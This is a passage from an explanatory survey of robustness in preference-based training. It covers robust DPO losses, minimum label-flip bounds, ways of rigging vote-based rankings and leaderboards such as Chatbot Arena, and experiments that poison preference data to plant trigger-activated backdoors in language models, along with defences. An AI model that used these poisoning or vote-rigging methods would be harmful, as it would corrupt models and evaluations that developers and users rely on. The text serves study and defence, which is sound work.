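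The fourth alternative, distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), minimises −β′ log E[σ(g)^(1/β′)], where β′ is a tuning constant. Fujisawa and colleagues report that its weight approaches 1, as in DPO, and conclude that none of the existing methods is redescending. Their result for Dr. DPO appears to be wrong. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the average of σ(g)^(1/β′), and a pair's weight in the gradient of that average is proportional to σ(g)^(1/β′) × σ(−g), which falls to zero. The published proof divides the weight by an average over the flipped pairs alone, but the loss averages over the whole dataset, which is almost entirely clean in this calculation.

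Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind DPO with a more robust measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice, they minimise the average of

−(1 + γ)σ(g)^γ + γσ(g)^(1 + γ)

The constant γ controls how strongly the loss discounts implausible labels, and was 2 in the main experiments. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(g)^γ σ(−g)², which approaches zero for an extreme flip because σ(g) approaches zero.

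Flipping a pair that is already in the data differs from adding a flipped pair because it also removes a correct label. The table compares the two cases. The last column gives the gradient shift from flipping a pair whose winner has a fitted probability of 99%, as a percentage of the shift from flipping an evenly matched pair with the same features.

| Loss | Limiting weight of an added flip | Shift at 99% relative to 50% |
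|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 100% |
| IPO | unlimited | 100% |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − c | 100% |
| Robust DPO | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) | 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0 | 0.2% |

IPO looks much less robust than DPO when an adversary adds pairs, but flipping a label shifts its gradient by a fixed multiple of the feature difference, as it does for DPO. If the model's gap between the two responses is already far above IPO's target, the correct label also pulls the gap down, almost as hard as the flipped label would.

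### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

The first experiment trained GPT2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. A separate sentiment classifier provided the true scores. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 10–40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every level of contamination, and its score fell only slightly as flips increased.

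Fujisawa and colleagues trained two small models on a cleaned-up set of 42,500 dialogues in which GPT-4 had written the preferred responses. A GPT-4 model then compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's own. Only the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 trained with Hölder-DPO won more than half of the comparisons. Hölder-DPO's advantage was smaller in a multilingual test with 40% of labels flipped. A 12-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of comparisons after Hölder-DPO, 62.0% after Dr. DPO and 60.2% after ordinary DPO.

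The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. If a fitted model gave every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the average probability would be the clean share of the data. Real probabilities are less extreme, so the estimate of the clean share is

average of σ(g) × (sum of σ(g)^γ) / (sum of σ(g)^(1 + γ))

The analyst subtracts this from 1 to get the contaminated share, then flags that share of the comparisons, starting with the least probable. In the film-review experiment, the estimates were accurate up to 20% contamination and too low beyond that. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24%, and 93% of the flagged labels were wrong. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but the share of flagged labels that were wrong fell to 83%.

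With no artificial flips added, the estimated share of corrupted comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues was about 25%. Removing the flagged comparisons improved every method tested, and ordinary DPO on the remaining data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full dataset.

But some of the flagged labels may be right. In one published example, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses help, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flip because the other response is more helpful, but an annotator trying to limit harm would also prefer the less informative response. They acknowledge that their method treats the majority view as the truth and filters out minority views as noise, which they consider inappropriate for questions of opinion.

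The estimator also counts ordinary disagreement as contamination. Suppose annotators honestly split 84 to 16 on every pair, as the agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors would suggest, and the model fits these shares perfectly. With γ = 2, the formula gives 13% contamination even though no label is wrong.

### An adversary who picks close calls

The theory behind Hölder-DPO makes a tail-contamination assumption, which is that the true model gives flipped labels such low probability that the average of σ(g)^γ over them is close to zero. With γ = 2, σ(g)^γ is 0.0001 for a flipped label on a pair that people judge 99 to 1, but 0.25 on a pair that they judge 50 to 50. The theory therefore doesn't cover an adversary who flips close calls.

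Hölder-DPO is also most sensitive to evenly matched pairs. With γ = 2, its weight is 6σ(g)²σ(−g)², which peaks at 0.375 when g = 0, compared with 0.5 for DPO at the same point. An adversary can look for evenly matched pairs whose feature differences all point in a useful direction, and each flip will keep much of its effect. The published tests do not cover this attack, because the artificial flips were random and the film-review experiment had removed the closest pairs.

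The loss has a special property at γ = 2 that explains its success with random flips. A comparison's loss with the correct label and its loss with the flipped label always add up to −1. If ℓ(g) is the first, the second is −1 − ℓ(g), and random flips at rate ε turn the expected loss into

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + ε(−1 − ℓ(g)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) − ε

For any flip rate ε below one half, this loss is lowest at the same weights as the clean loss. In a very large dataset, randomly flipping even 40% of the preferences would therefore leave the fitted model unchanged.

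The same property causes problems when annotators disagree. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the average loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(g) − (1 − p), where g is now the gap between A and B. For any p above one half, this loss keeps falling as g goes to infinity, so 52 wins in 100 give the same best fit as 99. If an adversary flips three of the 52 wins, B has the majority and the best fit jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the same three flips change the gap from 0.08 to −0.04. Training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, but after the flips it still pushes the model towards certainty in the wrong preference.

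This happens because the loss approximates an integral with an average over the observed labels, a step that Fujisawa and colleagues call coarse. Summing over both possible outcomes of each comparison would restore a finite gap. But even if extreme flips had vanishing influence, that would not limit what an adversary could do with many moderate ones.

### The fewest flips that produce a chosen model

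An adversary may want a particular reward model instead of just a large error. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derived lower and upper bounds on the number of flips this takes. Their main results concern a linear reward model with n fixed features and N pairs of responses. Let aᵢ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in pair i, and vᵢ the feature difference between the first response and the second. At the minimum of the loss,

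Σ σ(θ·vᵢ)vᵢ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The labels appear only on the right-hand side, which is a list of n numbers, so any two sets of labels with the same right-hand side produce the same reward model.

Suppose one attack produces the chosen model by changing the N shares by the amounts in a list Δ. Its cost is the sum of their sizes, which is the number of flips if each pair has one label. Write PΔ for the part of Δ that affects Σ aᵢvᵢ. Formally, it is the projection of Δ onto the space spanned by the rows of the feature-difference matrix. The rest of Δ has no effect on the fitted model. The cheapest attack that gives the same model costs at least

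‖PΔ‖² / max|PΔ|

where ‖PΔ‖² is the sum of squares of the entries and max|PΔ| is the size of the largest. The proof is short. Any attack ζ with the same result has the same projection, so multiplying its entries by those of PΔ and adding up gives exactly ‖PΔ‖². This sum cannot exceed the cost of ζ times the largest entry of PΔ.

The upper bound is the sum of the sizes of the entries of PΔ, provided these changes keep every share between 0 and 1. If they push some share outside that range by up to α, the bound is instead the cost of the mixture

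(αΔ + κPΔ) / (α + κ)

where κ is the smallest distance between any share after the original attack and the nearer of 0 and 1. The upper bound is never more than the cost of the original attack.

For example, suppose the responses in 100 pairs differ in one feature, by 1 unit in 50 pairs and by 3 units in the other 50, and annotators prefer the response with the higher value 80% of the time. An attack that lowers this share to 20% in the first group requires 50 × 0.6 = 30 flips. The entries of PΔ are then −0.06 in the first group and −0.18 in the second. The lower bound is 1.8 / 0.18 = 10 flips and the upper bound is 12. The true minimum is 10, because each flip in the second group affects the fit three times as much as one in the first, so 10 flips there have the same effect as the attack's 30.

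An attacker can often use fewer flips when there are few features relative to records, because P keeps at most n of the N dimensions of Δ. If flips fall at random, only about n/N of ‖Δ‖² remains in ‖PΔ‖². For one language model and one public dataset that Kusaka and colleagues used, with 4,096 features and 160,800 comparisons, this share is 2.5%. The rest of the original attack has no effect on the fitted model, so fewer flips may achieve the same result. They also proved that adding features while keeping the existing ones never lowers the minimum number of flips needed to reach a given target. In their simulations, the number of flips could be reduced once there were more than about five times as many records as features.

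For a developer, the lower bound is the more useful of the two. An untrusted annotator who labels k pairs cannot produce any reward model whose lower bound is above k. But the guarantee covers only exact targets, and an adversary who would accept any of several harmful models can aim for the one that requires the fewest corrupted labels. The guarantee also assumes that an adversary can change the shares by fractions of a label and that the developer's training finds the exact minimum.

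If the developer also trains the features, the minimum can be much lower. In the worst case, the n conditions that the labels must satisfy reduce to one. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic for real training, because it may produce a different reward model that fits the same labels equally well.

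## Rankings and leaderboards built from votes

Corrupted votes cannot drive a ranking to infinity, so *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) measures how much corruption it takes to change a ranking by a given amount. On some leaderboards that rank language models by votes, a few votes decided which model came first.

### Three ways to combine rankings

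The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they order differently. Dividing it by the total number of pairs gives a normalized distance between 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed rankings. For example, the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A disagree about A and B and about A and C, so their distance is 2 and their normalized distance is 2/3.

Three common rules turn many voters' rankings into one:

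- The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest average Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings, much as the median minimises the average distance to a set of numbers.
- The Borda rule orders the items by their average rank.
- The Copeland rule gives each item a point for every other item that a majority ranks below it, takes away a point for every item that a majority ranks above it, and orders the items by their totals.

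Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, note that the Kemeny rule always puts an item first if it beats every other item in a head-to-head majority vote. But computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many items. The other two rules are easy to compute.

Suppose 15 voters rank three items A, B, C and another 10 rank them B, C, A. The ranking A, B, C has 20 disagreements with the voters in total, compared with 25 for B, A, C and 30 for B, C, A, so it is the Kemeny ranking. Copeland gives the same order, because A beats both B and C by 15 votes to 10. Under Borda, the average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C. B comes first because Borda takes account of how far apart voters place two items, and the 10 voters who prefer B to A put A last.

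The three rules agree when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as either of the other two. The example fails this condition because B beats C unanimously but A beats C by only 15 to 10.

### The breakdown function

For a rule T and a population of rankings p, Goibert and colleagues define the breakdown function as

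ε*(δ) = inf { ε > 0 : sup d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ }, with the supremum over all q within total variation distance ε of p

For a ranking method, the breakdown point at threshold δ is the smallest share of corrupted rankings that can move the result by a distance of δ or more. It resembles the threshold breakdown point for numerical estimates, except that the shift is measured as a distance between rankings.

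The table shows how many of the 25 voters an adversary must replace to reverse a given number of pairs in each rule's original result.

| Pairs reversed | Kemeny or Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 (12%) | 9 (36%) |
| All 3 | 13 (52%) | 9 (36%) |

If three voters switch from A, B, C to B, C, A, then A loses to both other items by 12 votes to 13 and falls from first to last under Kemeny and Copeland. A full reversal under either method requires a majority for C over B. No voter originally ranks C above B, so the adversary must replace 13 voters. Under Borda, nine voters switching to C, A, B can fully reverse the ranking if seven come from the larger group and two from the smaller. The ranks then add up to 49 for C, 50 for A and 51 for B.

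Borda is therefore easier to disturb slightly but harder to disturb moderately. In an example with four items, Goibert and colleagues also found that no rule they compared was the most robust at every distance.

With ten items there are 3.6 million possible rankings, so searching for the cheapest corruption soon becomes impractical. Goibert and colleagues derive bounds instead. Suppose σ is a ranking at distance δ or more from the current result. Before σ can win, its average distance to the voters must fall to the level of every rival ranking ν. The lower bound is the smallest value, over all such σ, of the largest value over ν of

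(average distance from σ − average distance from ν) / max [d(σ′, σ) − d(σ′, ν)]

The numerator is the current gap between the two rankings, and the denominator is the most that one voter's ranking σ′ can favour ν over σ. This bound holds for any rule that minimises an average distance. The upper bound applies only to Kemeny and comes from an attack that moves voters from the Kemeny ranking to its exact reverse.

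A changed vote counts twice in both formulas, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so halving the bounds gives the share of voters. In the three-item example, both bounds are 0.2 for one or two reversed pairs and 1 for all three. Halving these gives 2.5 and 12.5 of the 25 voters, which round up to the 3 and 13 in the table.

In the four-item example, the attack reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking with a corruption budget of less than 5%, which by the same halving means it changed fewer than 2.5% of the voters. A ranking's fragility depends heavily on how much voters agree. When almost all of them submit the same ranking, an adversary must change nearly half of them to alter the result, but a tiny change can reverse it completely when every ranking is about equally common. In an intermediate case, voters are split between two rankings that differ only in the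 order of two neighbouring items. The overall order is then secure, but changing a few votes can swap the two neighbours. Goibert and colleagues suggest that fake reviews exploit this, because a small number of them can lift a product above its closest competitors.

### Allowing ties

A ranking rule that allows ties does not have to order items that voters barely distinguish. Goibert and colleagues propose starting from the Kemeny ranking and merging neighbouring items into tied groups. Two items can be in the same group only if the proportion of voters who prefer one to the other is within θ of 50%, where θ is a threshold the analyst sets.

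Closeness in pairwise votes is not transitive. In one example, 52% of voters prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, but 70% prefer B to D. With a low threshold, B and C can tie or C and D can tie, but all three cannot. Downward Merge repeatedly merges the groups with the largest difference that the threshold allows, until no permitted merger remains.

With θ = 0.15, A and B tie in the three-item example, with C last. If three voters again switch to B, C, A, then B comes first and the other two tie. The adversary has broken one tie and created another without reversing any strict preference, whereas the same three votes reversed two strict preferences when ties were not allowed.

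Declaring all items tied would make the ranking impossible to corrupt but useless, like an estimator that always returns zero. Goibert and colleagues therefore compared robustness with the average distance between the result and the voters' rankings. In simulations with four items, their method was much more robust than Kemeny when some items were close, and it fitted the voters' rankings almost as well. It did not improve on Kemeny when voters were nearly unanimous or nearly indifferent. They did not test long rankings, for which the breakdown function is very hard to compute.

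### Voters on a network and corrupted pairs

Le Caillec and colleagues study voting without a central authority to count the votes. Each voter encodes a ranking as a list of numbers and repeatedly averages it with a neighbour's list. Once the lists are nearly identical, each voter converts the average back into a ranking. For the Borda count, the encoding is the list of ranks.

Their robustness guarantee follows from the size of the encodings. Changing one of N votes moves the average by at most 2L/N, where L is the length of the longest encoding vector. If the average can move a distance r before the order changes, corrupting a smaller share of the votes than r/(2L) cannot change the ranking. For Borda in the three-item example, r is 0.14 and L is 3.74, so the ranking is guaranteed to hold if less than 1.9% of the votes are corrupted. With 25 voters, that is less than one voter, while the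 true figure is two.

In a simulation with 3,000 voters and seven items, the corrupted voters all submitted the reverse of the true ranking. Early in the exchange, Copeland started to fail at lower levels of corruption than Borda, but its errors were smaller once the corruption had spread through the network. Both rules withstood far more corruption than the guarantee covers. However, the corrupted voters all used the same false ranking and followed the averaging procedure honestly, so a more sophisticated attack might need fewer corrupted voters.

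Leaderboards usually collect pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings. In 2020, Agarwal, Agarwal, Khanna and Patil studied when corrupted comparisons still identify the true Bradley–Terry scores. Goibert and colleagues describe that work as limiting how far the adversary can change the win shares of pairs, rather than limiting the total variation distance.

Identification is sometimes possible because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With three items and plenty of data, corrupting one pair breaks this equation, but any of the three pairs could be the false one. With four items and all six pairs compared, the corrupted pair breaks two of the four equations, and no other pair appears in both. An analyst who knows that at most one pair is corrupt can therefore find it and recover the scores from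 the other five. If the adversary consistently corrupts two of an item's three pairs, the item's false score fits five of the six pairs, while its true score fits only four.

### Two votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score. By May 2025, it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

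Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how few votes need to be deleted to change the order at the top of a leaderboard. They applied the approximate maximum influence method to the gap between two models' scores and confirmed each change by refitting without the deleted votes, so the counts below are upper limits on the number of deletions needed.

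| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that changed the top model | Share of votes | Deletions that changed the set of joint leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
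| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 92 |

The two votes were both losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one comparison, a user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Both winners ranked far lower. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper sometimes gives the two versions in the opposite order, but deleting a model's losses can only help it.)

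A model's Bradley–Terry score drops most when it loses to a weak opponent. Huang, Shen and colleagues took two such votes that GPT-4 lost and showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. The votes may have been careless, but they may also have been honest, since the Vicuna answer was much shorter and some users prefer short answers.

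Deleting three votes also changed the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. In a ranking of teams across the history of the NBA, the main North American basketball league, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team.

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model datasets. It has 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues think its questions and its judges' expertise explain this robustness. But when a language model judged MT-bench, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.67%), a larger share than in any of the crowdsourced datasets, so the questions, or the choice of only six models, probably matter more than the judges.

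### Were the leaders simply tied?

The top two GPT-4 versions may have been statistically tied, in which case their order meant nothing in the first place. A test by Huang, Shen and colleagues supports this: they deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, and the top model changed in 23 of the trials. Randomly deleting a share α of the data typically moves an estimate by √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, or 0.1 for α = 1%. For the order to change in 23% of trials, the gap between the two models must have been only about 0.07 standard errors.

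The site also publishes rankings that allow for sampling error. It calculates a confidence interval for each score by repeatedly resampling the votes, and a model shares first place unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own. The last column of the table uses this ranking. In Chatbot Arena, deleting 29 votes was enough to add another model to the joint leaders. In Search Arena, adding a joint leader took fewer deletions than replacing the top model.

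These results only partly answer the objection. The confidence intervals remove the false precision that made two votes look decisive, but create a new boundary between models that share first place and those that do not. If a model is just outside that boundary, a few votes will move it inside. Huang, Shen and colleagues also removed every comparison involving the models in second to fifth place, which left the leader with a wider margin. Changing the top model then took 63 deletions, about 0.1% of the original dataset. Reporting ties therefore does not make a ranking robust to the deletion of a few chosen votes.

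Careless voting can also change the rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which randomly labeling 10% of the votes moved two models by up to five places.

### How many votes an attacker would need

The deletion test does not show how easily someone could rig a leaderboard. It identifies the decisive votes from the full dataset, after the votes have been cast. An outside attacker can add votes but not delete them, and the site chooses which models each voter sees.

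In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many interactions an attacker would need to manipulate the rankings, counting every prompt the attacker submits, with or without a vote, as an interaction. They used a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed that the attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present.

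| Change in a model's rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes.

The number of interactions can be lower, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all scores together and a vote between two other models can affect the target's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attackers who exploit this. With 20,000 interactions, they raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when they used only votes involving that model. They write in their summary that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but their main simulations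 use 20,000 or more, and many of the models they promoted were in the middle or lower part of the table. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

### Defences

Huang, Nasr and colleagues compare defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack. If an attack needs N interactions and each account allows m, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. With a limit of 100 interactions per account, moving the second-placed model to first would take 450 accounts. Logins make each account more expensive, and tests that distinguish people from bots make each interaction more expensive. They estimate that the total cost without any defences would be about $440.

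They also suggest rejecting repeated prompts, which they estimate would raise the cost by about $2.20 per interaction, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. The real increase may be much smaller, since Min and colleagues' simulated attacks still worked with new prompts.

A statistical test can flag users whose votes would be too improbable if they came from an ordinary user. In simulations, the test detected attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Adding a little noise to the published scores made the second group detectable too, because their votes then followed the altered scores. More noise improved detection but made the published ranking less accurate.

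Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but attackers can vary their votes.
- A version of the statistical test caught some attacks, but its detection rate fell sharply when attackers mixed in ordinary votes.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the gain from the strongest attacks from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 at the strictest setting.

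The last of these is a form of trimming, and it also removes honest votes. At the strictest setting, it discards any new win by a model whose expected chance of winning is below 30%. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the filter would delete every new vote for B and leave only A's wins. It would probably also have discarded the two surprise defeats in Chatbot Arena, whether they were honest or not.

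By January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on how often users could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was also adding logins and more bot checks. Its operators were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard at that time.

Arena's listing rules give some protection against rankings based on too little data. Under a policy last updated in April, Arena (2026) requires developers to keep a model available for at least 30 days and treats the scores of unreleased models as preliminary. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model's rating to stabilise over at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it. But 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents still leave a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

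## Experiments with poisoned preference data

Researchers measure the effects of data poisoning by corrupting a share of a preference dataset, training a language model on it and recording how the model's behaviour changes. In most of these experiments, they try to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Attacks have succeeded with about 0.5% to 5% of the comparisons corrupted, but the overall share does not predict the risk well.

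### Why a small overall share can be enough

Suppose an adversary controls 500 of 100,000 comparisons, and all 500 contain a phrase found in only 20 honest ones. The poisoned share of the dataset is 0.5%, but the share among comparisons with that phrase is 500/520, or 96%. If the honest comparisons favour a refusal and the poisoned ones favour a harmful answer, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 520 records scores the harmful answer log(500/20) = 3.2 higher than the refusal. With 21 poisoned records, or 0.02% of the dataset, the harmful answer would still win a majority of the comparisons containing the phrase.

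A bound on average error does not rule out failure on a rare phrase. The phrase occurs in 0.02% of the honest comparisons, so a model that fails every time it appears loses only 0.02 percentage points of average accuracy. The model could fail on every prompt with the phrase and still meet a guarantee of at most 0.5% error. If the adversary invents a phrase that no honest user writes, every comparison containing it is poisoned, however large the dataset is.

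### Early attacks on reward models

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used to train a reward model, then used that model to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) that Rando and Tramèr had to poison at least 4% of the data to make the policy harmful. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated an attack on code-generation systems through user feedback.

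Corrupting a reward model is easier than corrupting the policy trained on it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a publicly released poisoned reward model with 7 billion parameters. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of 1,580 comparisons that the model had judged correctly without it. But a reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy produces one during training, and a policy that almost always refuses will rarely do so. This may be why PPO has been relatively hard to poison.

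### Half a percent against DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned the DPO training of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 42,537 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and flipped the labels of some comparisons whose prompts carried a trigger. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the trained models' responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

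| Poisoned share | Records chosen at random | Records chosen for their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With chosen records, poisoning 0.5% of the data (about 212 comparisons) was as harmful as poisoning 4% at random. But after two passes, the same 0.5% gave a rating of 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random records. Developers usually train a reward model for only one pass, so results from five passes may overstate the danger.

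The 0.5% figure also depends on a well-informed adversary. The researchers ranked the records using a copy of the model already trained on the clean data. The most effective records differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

The comparison with PPO is indirect, because the 4% figure comes from the 2023 study and Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO. DPO also needed about 4–5% when the poisoned records were chosen at random. The difference lies mainly in how the records were chosen. Selecting them deliberately made DPO much easier to poison, but it had not helped against PPO when Rando and Tramèr selected records by their reward gaps.

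Attacks without a trigger had to corrupt far more of the data. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for their effect, did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. This fits the local-share argument, since an adversary without a trigger must outweigh the honest comparisons across the whole dataset.

### PoisonBench

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with DPO, in eight scenarios. Four scenarios aimed to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers poisoned 3% of the HH dataset and measured how much more often the model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

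The average increase across the four targets ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Results also varied widely within a single model, with Llama-2-7b mentioning Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4. Without the trigger, the frequency of mentions usually changed by less than 2 points, so an ordinary test would probably miss the backdoor.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the average increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

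In the other four scenarios, the researchers tried to make responses less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions when the trigger was present. They poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with a rating for each quality, and scored the results with a separate reward model. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the language model, but honesty never fell by more than 12 points.

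Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted frequency of mentions is

f = exp(143.4r − 7.41)

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoned data, 4.5% when 3% of the data is poisoned, and 79% when 5% is.

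They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but this formula does not support that. When 0.1% of the data is poisoned, it predicts that the frequency rises by only about 15%, from 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula is also unreliable in places. For the same model, it predicts that 189% of responses will mention Trump when 3% of the data is poisoned. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the share and number of poisoned records rose together, so the curve cannot show which matters.

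The choice of training method made only a modest difference. In a test on Llama-2-7b that targeted helpfulness and harmlessness, the average fall was 30.0 points for DPO, 28.6 for robust DPO and 22.7 for IPO. Robust DPO corrects for labels flipped at random, so it unsurprisingly gave little protection against flips tied to a trigger.

The trigger phrase mattered much more. Across eight phrases, the increase in Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points, so a model that appears resistant to one phrase may be very vulnerable to another.

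### How many records an attacker needs in theory

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many comparisons an adversary must add to n clean ones to make the trained policy nearly match a chosen target. They ran no experiments. Their results cover rewards that are linear in fixed features and policies whose log probabilities are linear, apart from the normalising constant.

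For RLHF, they proved that an adversary needs at most about

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28

added comparisons, where ω is the list of reward weights that produces the target policy and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For DPO, they proved that an adversary needs at least about

λ(‖θ − θ_ref‖ − e)² / 0.28 − n

where θ and θ_ref are the weights of the target policy and the starting model, and e is the permitted error. The DPO limit grows with the square of the distance between these weights. Nika and colleagues infer that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model.

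The bounds are too loose to predict practical thresholds, so they do not contradict the experiments, in which DPO was easier to poison. With λ = 1 and the 42,537 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the DPO limit stays below zero until the distance exceeds about 109. If ω has length 1, the RLHF formula allows for about seven poisoned comparisons for every clean one.

Their adversary can also add a pair with any chosen feature difference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a more limited adversary that can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, as Kusaka and colleagues do in their minimum-flip bounds. The paper notes that flipping labels affects the policy less directly and less predictably than changing numerical rewards.

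### Feedback votes from a single user

Ordinary users can vote on a model's answers, even though they cannot write its training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who tries to spread false information through these votes. Their main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta with KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. The training set had 2,000 records, of which 10% were poisoned, and UltraFeedback supplied the data representing honest users.

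The model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterward, depending on the version of the attack. In a similar test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

Adding more clean data did little to stop the attack. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. That was half as many poisoned records as in the main experiment, and their share of the data, about 1%, was a tenth as large. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends primarily on the number of poisoned records.

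The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With datasets of up to 5,000 records, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was an exception. After training on the standard 2,000 records, the model wrote the unsafe pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than replacing what it knows.

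The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the figures it reports are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The experiments therefore show that one persistent user could shift some behaviours of a small model, but they are weak evidence that such a user could make it assert arbitrary falsehoods in conversation.

### Poison in more than one training stage

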